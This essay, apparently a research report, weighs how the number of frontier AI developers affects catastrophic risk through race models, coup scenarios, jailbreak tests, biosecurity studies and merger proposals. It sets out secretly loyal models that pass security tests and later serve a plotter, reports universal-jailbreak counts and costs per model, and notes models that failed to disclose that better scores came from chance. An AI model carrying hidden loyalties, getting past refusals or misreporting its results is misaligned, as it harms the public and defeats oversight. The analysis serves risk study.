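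These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of the real industry. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If it is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research, which attributes to the contest any speed not produced by the other terms. The calibration therefore cannot test whether real developers hurry because of the prize. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour.

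The 50% research share is at least plausible. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites one developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model assumes 55% for capability and safety research together.

The effect of adding developers depends on how much danger each new one brings. In Gan's main version, total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so each accounts for a smaller share when there are more of them. Gan also tries a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. With the same inputs, the value of a month that a racing developer demands is 7.5% with two developers, 8.25% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each developer hurries about as much as it would with fewer rivals, but total risk still rises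 in Gan's calculations because more developers are doing dangerous work.

One developer's restraint reduces risk less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint and expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution.

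In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would keep without winning, where N is the number of developers. This condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each would keep without winning, and with five, more than fifteen times. Slowing down to set an example therefore seems to work best when there are few rivals.

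Extra safety spending alone also has a limited effect. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers increase their capability research to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement in which AI companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

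Sharing all findings immediately would remove both the contest and the hazard externality, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance everyone. Existing open-weight models fall far short of this because they come out months behind the leaders and developers keep many of their methods private.

A common rule for competing developers may need an antitrust waiver. Gan's model supports treating agreements on research pace or safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model does not include prices or customer demand, and Gan does not claim it shows that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

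### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people instead, using a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes and repeats with AI models as players. In each round, two players choose safe or unsafe development without first seeing each other's choice. Unsafe development is faster, but it increases a player's chance of losing everything they have earned. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round.

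In a laboratory game, players often chose unsafe development, even in the version where the maximum risk of losing everything was 90%. Players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the hazard externality cannot explain these choices. The game is weak evidence about companies with boards and safety staff, but it suggests that a developer's position in the race matters as well as the number of rivals.

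### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that competition can make developers safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", a leading developer improves its reputation by adopting a good safety practice, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid looking worse. Customers may prefer a model that does not leak data or delete files, researchers may prefer an employer they trust, and courts may make a careless developer pay for harm. Pressure from customers and researchers depends on there being several developers, because they can only leave one if they can switch to another.

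A small change to Armstrong's model shows what this argument requires. Suppose customers and recruits give back a fraction v of the speed that precautions cost. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the safety level becomes

s = μ/(e·n·(1 − v)), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60% if v = 0.5, and to zero if v = 0.8. Competition over safety can therefore outweigh the effect of more rivals, but only if the market makes up for most of the disadvantage of being cautious.

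Developers probably benefit much less commercially from caution about catastrophic risks than from making their products reliable. A customer benefits from a reliable coding assistant but bears only a tiny part of the harm if the developer's next model helps somebody build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such harm to third parties as a market failure and warns that developers that delay releases for testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

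Liability could narrow the gap, since it makes a developer pay for harm to others. In Tan's model, the player that deploys would have to risk forfeiting twice the loss the catastrophe would cause one player. Nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, and after the worst ones no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers forfeit a deposit if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

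The best evidence for a race to the top is that developers have copied safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that linked stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies, so competition was not the only cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures but finds little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

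Developers have been less reliable in keeping promises that might weaken their competitive position. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic that month. His move fits the argument about recruits, although the risk of losing him did not lead OpenAI to preserve the team.

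Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, which shows that a developer known for its concern about safety can succeed commercially. But many customers may have chosen its models just because they are good at coding, so the growth does not show that customers pay for caution.

Developers also treat similar capabilities differently. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 a few months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking abilities.

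Anthropic and Z.ai compete in the same global market, so the number of rivals is a poor explanation for the difference between them. Z.ai's position behind the leaders may explain part of it, as in the experiment, and so may its business model and its country's laws. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's example did not lead Z.ai to keep its model closed.

The leading developers' models also share some faults. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, neither OpenAI's model nor Anthropic's properly disclosed that its better scores came from chance. Competition for customers had not removed this dishonesty, which customers presumably dislike. The race to the top seems to work for safety practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice, but much less well for those that would make a developer lose its lead.

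### The number of rivals, the closeness of the race and the prize

The number of developers matters most when it is very small. In Armstrong's model with no information, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is zero with one team, 50% with two, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. In Gan's model, a lone developer would behave like the coordinated industry, with a 6% risk. The second developer raises this to 53% and the third to 75%, but the fourth adds only six percentage points and the fifth adds none. In these models, reducing the number of developers from twenty to ten would make each one only slightly more careful, if at all.

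Much of the effect of adding developers comes from the smaller gap between the top two. In Armstrong's model, when every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team and on the enmity between teams. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the capability range and n is the number of teams, so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. A merger between two developers far behind the leader would therefore change little, while a merger between the leader and its closest rival could give the new company time to be careful. By that standard the present race is dangerous, since the best closed models were only about six weeks apart in October 2026.

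The prize for arriving first probably matters more than either. In Armstrong's formula with no information, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) appear only as a product, so halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study agreements in which the winner shares its profits, which would make losing less bad. In Tan's model, once the follower gets half the prize, no prize is large enough to make a player rush. In Gan's model with three developers, removing the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, whereas removing one developer lowers it only to 53%. Gan's fitted κ weakens that comparison, but the other two models point the same way without it.

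Nobody knows how large the prize for leading in AI really is. An essay in Lawfare argues that it may be small, because AI knowledge leaks quickly and AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept overtaking each other, which supports this view. The prize will be much larger if automated research lets a leader pull ahead permanently.

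Developers and governments act on the reward they expect from AI, which some believe will be enormous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the hope of global dominance could push the United States and China into a race to the bottom on safety, although they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Reducing the number of American developers would not remove the rivalry between the two countries.

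## What goes wrong with too few developers and with too many

In models of AI races, a lone developer is usually the safest because it has no rival to beat. Those models leave out what the developer might do with its power, and they mostly assume that a developer that wants to be careful knows how. Having many developers makes it harder for any one of them to seize control. But each can make a mistake that harms everyone, and a criminal who is refused by one AI system can try another.

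### From a large lead to a seizure of power

Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, so these people can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could remove this protection. A very small group, or even one person, might then take over an established democracy.

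The most direct way for a leader to stop needing the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants is to replace them with AI systems that are all loyal to that leader.

The head of a developer could gain power without commanding an army by having a model trained to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass security tests, the armed forces would install it in autonomous weapons, and only later would it act on that loyalty. If the developer uses its models to build their successors, the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next.

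A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself. With exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, senior people in an AI project or a government could build up enough power to stage a coup.

It is easier to seize power with AI when one developer has a large lead. If a developer is a year ahead, outsiders may have no model good enough to find a secret loyalty in its systems or defend against its cyberattacks. If it supplies the whole army, one secret loyalty reaches every unit. With two suppliers, a plotter would have to corrupt both or defeat the forces that use the other supplier's systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several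 groups, so that no faction has exclusive access.

Having more developers protects better against a coup by a developer than against one by a president. A president who wants obedient AI soldiers needs only one willing supplier, which is easier to find when there are many developers.

The argument is about AI that does not exist yet. Today's models cannot replace an army, and the leading developers are so close in capability that exclusive access to the best models would probably not last long. The danger would grow if automated research made leads much longer, or if developers waited longer to release their best models.

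A large lead can be dangerous even if nobody uses it. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that superintelligent AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and others expect espionage to erode any advantage. But a state that believes the threat is real may be quicker to strike in a crisis. This danger depends on the gap between countries, so ten American developers far ahead of China could frighten the Chinese government as much as one could.

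### One flaw or one choice, copied everywhere

A developer can cause a disaster by mistake even if it has no ambition to rule. People who do the same job make different errors, but every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model, a hidden flaw could affect them all at once.

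Having several frontier developers helps customers because they can compare models and switch. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, they would have had to use much weaker models. A lone developer also couldn't test its model with another company's frontier model. It could use one copy of its model to check another, but both might miss the same problem.

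Developers make choices about values when they decide which requests a model refuses and how it answers contested moral questions. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power private governance. Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them properly reviewed. A single frontier developer could easily meet all four conditions.

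A market with several developers may have less variety than it appears to. Marciniak points out that different models can depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. The models can also share flaws, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in Epoch AI's research test. Having five developers gives little more protection against a flaw than having one if all their models share it.

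### The unilateralist's curse

If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, even when they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

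In their model, each of n agents estimates the value of an action. The estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, and the agent acts if the result is positive. Suppose the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is good. All n agents get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each frontier developer independently has a 1% chance of mistakenly publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, the chance that at least one of five developers does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With fifty developers, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

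The risk in the formula depends on the number of chances to make a mistake, and developers are only one source of those chances. A single developer that makes fifty such decisions, with independent errors, also has a 39% chance of getting at least one wrong. A fast developer may make those fifty decisions within a few years, so slowing down can reduce the risk per year without changing the number of developers.

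Real developers also differ in how likely they are to make an error. If the first five each have a 1% chance of error and the next 45 each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the fifty makes an error is 62%. Competition may raise every developer's chance of error by making them less cautious.

### When developers make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for developers that read the same research, use similar tests and hire each other's staff. The table shows what happens if some errors are shared. In the "half shared" rows, there is a 50% chance that all developers reach the same judgment, right or wrong, and otherwise they judge independently. Each developer still has a 1% chance of error.

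| Developers | Errors | At least one developer is wrong | All are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | Half shared | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Fully shared | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | Independent | 39% | Practically zero |
| 50 | Half shared | 20% | 0.5% |
| 50 | Fully shared | 1% | 1% |

When developers tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that any of them is wrong but much more likely that all of them are. The expected number of mistaken developers is the same whether or not their errors are independent, at 0.05 for five developers and 0.5 for fifty. Whether independent errors are safer therefore depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. One is enough if the mistake is publishing dangerous weights. If the danger is a flaw in a model that runs critical services, other developers' models can take over as long as they don't have the same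 flaw.

Sharing information can also reduce p itself. If one developer's tests show that a model is dangerous and the others see the results, fewer of them should misjudge a similar model. Bostrom and colleagues suggest pooling data and reasoning, or holding a vote among those able to act. Agents who cannot communicate can still require stronger evidence before acting. In an example where the true value and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two agents is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1.

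*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that agents who know they are fallible will act conservatively. This weakens the unilateralist’s curse for developers that care about the common good and realise how many others face the same choice. It helps less if a developer expects to profit from a release while others bear the harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse has done more good than harm. A lot of progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons.

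The same arithmetic favours having many developers when the action is beneficial. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of finding an important safety method, fifty independent developers have a 39% chance per year that at least one finds it, although the others benefit only if the finder shares it. This argument for many developers is weaker when a harmful action would be irreversible, because later success cannot make up for a permanent catastrophe.

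### The weakest safeguard

Someone who wants to misuse AI can look for the model that is easiest to misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get around this with prompts designed for the purpose, called jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into attacks on four flagship models. They tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas.

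| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The strong safeguards on Claude and GPT did not stop an attacker from using Grok. The zeros don't prove that those two models are secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The tests date from July 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

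Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one has weak safeguards, but stricter standards can reduce that risk more than having fewer developers. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having weak safeguards, as two of these four did. The chance that at least one is weak is 88% with three developers and 99.9% with ten, so reducing ten developers to three would hardly help. If stricter standards cut each developer's chance to 1%, the risk with ten would be under 10%.

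Open-weight models make such standards hard to enforce. Users can often cheaply undo a downloaded model's safety training by training it further, or remove the filters around it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute tested removing dangerous material from protein models' training data, a method that is more resistant to tampering. This reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the lost abilities.

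The danger of a weak safeguard depends on what the model can do. If only the two leading models can help with an attack, eighteen weaker models with poor safeguards add little danger. But followers reach a given capability within months of the leaders, so the weaker models may soon be able to help as well.

### Who gets the capability first

Capabilities that help attackers often help defenders too. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help a criminal break into a system or help its owner fix it. The effect of withholding such a model depends on who else can get a similar one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this as a contest between sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

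Both may eventually find a substitute for the withheld model, for example by using a rival's. The attackers may also steal its weights. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld capability at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would therefore have given a new capability to the other 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders, and to nearly all opportunistic criminals, who have few other ways of getting it. Commey finds that immediate release, withholding and a head start for defenders are each best under some assumptions.

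A head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose deployment takes six months on average (μ = 2), attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate (λ), and the head start lasts six months. The defenders then succeed 52% of the time. Doubling the head start to a year raises this to 64%, while doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 74%. More developers provide more possible substitutes, which increases λ. If λ doubles, the defenders' success rate falls from 52% to 44%.

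Cybersecurity provides a rough test of these ideas. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which selected defenders were using to find vulnerabilities. If fixes took six months on average, as in the example, defenders would have deployed just under half of them by then. Finding vulnerabilities quickly helps much less if software owners are slow to install fixes.

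A head start is harder to use in biology than in software, because nobody can distribute a new vaccine around the world in a day, as a company can with an update.

### How much AI helps with biological weapons

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

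Laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

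Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Participants with AI got further on average, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the main result runs from about 0.25 to 2.6 times the control group's success rate. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, or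 about people who already have laboratory skills.

Those people may be the greater concern. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, and Gounder stresses that no law required it to. Someone with the same aim could turn to a developer that doesn't look for such users.

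Terrorism researchers disagree about how worried to be about AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools and that many feared threats remain hypothetical. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, however, reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Both views could be right, because past terrorists' habits are a good guide to typical attacks but not to the rare ones that kill the most people.

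### Losing influence slowly

People could lose control of their future without a coup, a terrorist attack or any single bad decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

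Competition pushes firms to hand decisions over to AI, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could try to protect their position through politics, but companies that gain from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

Economic growth could hide a fall in labour's share of income. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose the economy becomes ten times as large while labour's share falls to 10%. Workers' total income would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. If land and energy prices doubled, workers could buy less of both than before, despite their higher incomes.

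Having many AI developers does not prevent any of this, because the pressure comes mainly from competition between the firms and states that use AI. Rivalry between developers may increase that pressure by making AI cheaper. A monopolist might slow the process by charging more, but it would also collect much of the income that people lost, which would make seizing power easier.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a long chain of events that people could break at several points. They could, for example, own shares in AI companies or vote for redistribution while they still have influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, noting that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A serious accident or mass unemployment could interrupt that progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* is probably right that aligning each model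 with its developer's wishes would not be enough, since those wishes would include beating competitors.

### Severity, reversibility and warning

The dangers differ in how much damage they could do, whether people could recover and how much time there would be to react.

| Danger | Where it is greatest | Worst plausible result | Can people undo it? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Few developers, large lead | Permanent rule by a small group | Hardly, once AI has replaced soldiers and police | Little, if loyalties are hidden |
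| Shared flaw | Few developers, or many with similar models | Loss of control over AI | Often, if a different model can take over | Some, from smaller failures |
| Mistaken release | Many developers | Depends on the model's capability | No for open weights, usually for hosted models | Months, if closed models reach the capability first |
| Misuse | Many developers with uneven safeguards | A pandemic | Mostly for cyberattacks, but not for deaths | Some, from tests and failed attempts |
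| Gradual disempowerment | Any number | Human extinction | Early on, but perhaps not later | Years, but hard to recognise |

A seizure of power has the worst combination of severity, permanence and secrecy. A pandemic could also kill a great many people, but the survivors could still change their laws and remove their leaders. This is a strong reason to avoid a single dominant developer, but not a decisive one, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely either event is.

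A warning about a dangerous flaw is useful only if somebody can act on it. A lone developer that discovers such a flaw in its hosted model can fix every copy with one update. If there were fifty developers, each would have to respond, and none could recall weights that people had already downloaded. But a lone developer might ignore the warning or keep it secret, whereas rivals and their customers would have reasons to publicise it.

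Gradual disempowerment leaves the most time to respond but may give governments the least prompting to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. Governments often act after disasters, and in this case there might not be one until people had already lost most of their influence.

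The first few rivals provide most of the protection against a shared flaw. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, going from one developer to three cuts the chance that all are wrong from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, while the chance that at least one is wrong rises only from 1% to about 3%. But in the models of racing, the second and third developers also reduce caution the most. The safest number of developers therefore depends heavily on whether two or three of them can be kept from racing.

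## Proposals to merge frontier development into one project

Merging two or three developers is the surest way to keep them from racing each other. Three designs have attracted the most interest: a US national project, a US project that includes allies, and an international laboratory with the sole right to train the most advanced models. They differ in who would control the models, who could use them, what would happen to companies such as OpenAI, and how the project would restrain outsiders.

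### A US national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects the government to act in response to an alarming event, such as an AI hacking critical systems or the discovery of Chinese spies inside American developers.

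The developers would then merge "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks). He thinks developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and doesn't expect outright nationalisation. The companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He leaves open who would legally own the models, but the government would command them and keep the military uses for itself. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, much as Boeing used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

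Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer other countries a deal modelled on the nuclear treaties. Countries that gave up building superintelligence and accepted limits on dangerous uses would share the peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. He would enforce these terms if necessary. His plan for dealing with China relies mainly on the United States staying ahead.

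### An American project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a fully state-run project very unlikely. Buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would start long legal and political fights. Belfield instead describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the companies, which would keep a share of the profits.

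The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in tiers and get access accordingly. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partnership would run its own computing cluster, probably in the United States. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave. They would have some bargaining power because the project would need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

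Users in member countries could reach the models through a central service. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies, which would adapt the models and sell access. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it.

Existing developers would join in stages. The partnership would start with a pilot training run. If that and later runs went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. Companies outside the partnership could still legally train their own frontier models, but they would have to use older chips. Limits on chip sales would hold back China too. Belfield rules out inviting China to join because the risk of espionage would be too high.

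### An international laboratory with exclusive rights

People often call an international project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. But no treaty stops other countries from building accelerators. A laboratory that copied CERN would therefore add one frontier developer and leave the others in place.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty under which only a multinational consortium could train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out of the treaty or violated it. *Taking control* (2023) develops the same proposal and adds a role for the consortium itself in preventing illegal development.

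Existing companies could still make AI for particular tasks. Member states would share the benefits of the consortium's work, starting with scientific results that had passed safety checks. The models would stay in one of the world's most secure facilities, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a cap of 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute and GPT-6 Astra about 940 times as much, so the ban would cover models that many companies can already train. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the cap would have to be about 180 times lower after five years. That is about three times the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that Belfield estimates cost $50,000 to train. Enforcing the cap would then mean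 watching for every run of that size, rather than watching a few giant data centres.

They also don't explain how to make such a ban politically feasible. MAGIC needs at least the United States and China to accept the same laboratory, whereas an allied project needs perhaps a dozen friendly governments to agree.

### The case for a single project

A merger would end the race among the companies that joined, which in Gan's model removes most of the risk of catastrophe. A real merger would probably reduce the risk by less, because teams inside the project could still compete with each other and a foreign rival might be close behind.

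A single project would also be easier to stop. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which AI improves so quickly that someone must decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay the next training run by three months. The head of a single project could order the delay, while separate companies would all have to agree to it. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with such rapid progress. MAGIC would expand its models only after proving the current ones safe, and would otherwise pause and wait for a breakthrough.

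The third argument is better security. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met even level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5, which might require staff to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and let investigators examine their finances and private lives. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose researchers to its competitors, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if the government requires it of all of them.

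But the government could set such a requirement without merging the projects, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. According to the paper, a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks the model weights would be harder to steal but cannot tell whether theft would become less likely.

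Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and the low rank for feasibility may matter more than the five first places, because the other advantages depend on the project getting started.

### Whether a merger would intensify the race with China

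Pooling American compute should lengthen the United States' lead, which would give it more time to be cautious. Forethought describes this as somewhat paradoxical, because the country would speed up so that it could slow down later.

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 give a rough idea of the gain. The five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows 11.3-fold a year, the extra lead is

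log(3.5)/log(11.3) = 0.52 years

or about six months. This is a one-time gain, and probably an overestimate, because much of that compute serves customers who would still want their chatbots and coding assistants.

China could respond by merging its own developers. If that only doubled the compute of its leading project, China would win back more than three of the six months. If it increased that project's compute 3.5-fold, the American merger would have gained no time at all. Forethought also expects an American merger to make China try harder to steal the project's weights, and suggests that it might provoke a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the project's chips would come from. Bureaucracy and a smaller variety of ideas could also slow the American project. Some people who fear a race would welcome that slowdown, but only if China slowed down too.

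Merging in order to beat China might also make the project harder to stop. If Congress had spent trillions of dollars on that goal, a director who proposed a three-month delay would face accusations of giving up the lead, and so might be unable to use the power to stop.

Belfield is more hopeful about an allied project, partly because it would be hard to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack with several governments and companies watching. The partnership could also give China edited versions of its risk assessments. Both seem to be advantages over a purely American project, but they do less to address the deeper problem that China would remain shut out of the most powerful technology in the world. In earlier work, Belfield lists three options for a state in that position: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalation.

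### Power in one place

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one developer has now, and no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. These conditions would make a coup easier.

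Belfield accepts part of this objection. He says the allied partnership would further concentrate power by going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It could also stifle experiments and impose one approach to training on everybody. He responds that rising costs are already concentrating power in a few companies. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, but five American developers were still training frontier models in late 2026. Counting only those five, a merger would raise the HHI for compute from about 2,200 to 10,000.

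Aschenbrenner thinks private developers are a greater danger than a government project, because the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that democracies have long experience of controlling armed forces through courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders, and that they don't control nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own arsenals.

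The weakness in this reply is that officers could no longer refuse orders once AI had replaced them, so a president would be as free of that check as a company head.

### Safeguards and what they depend on

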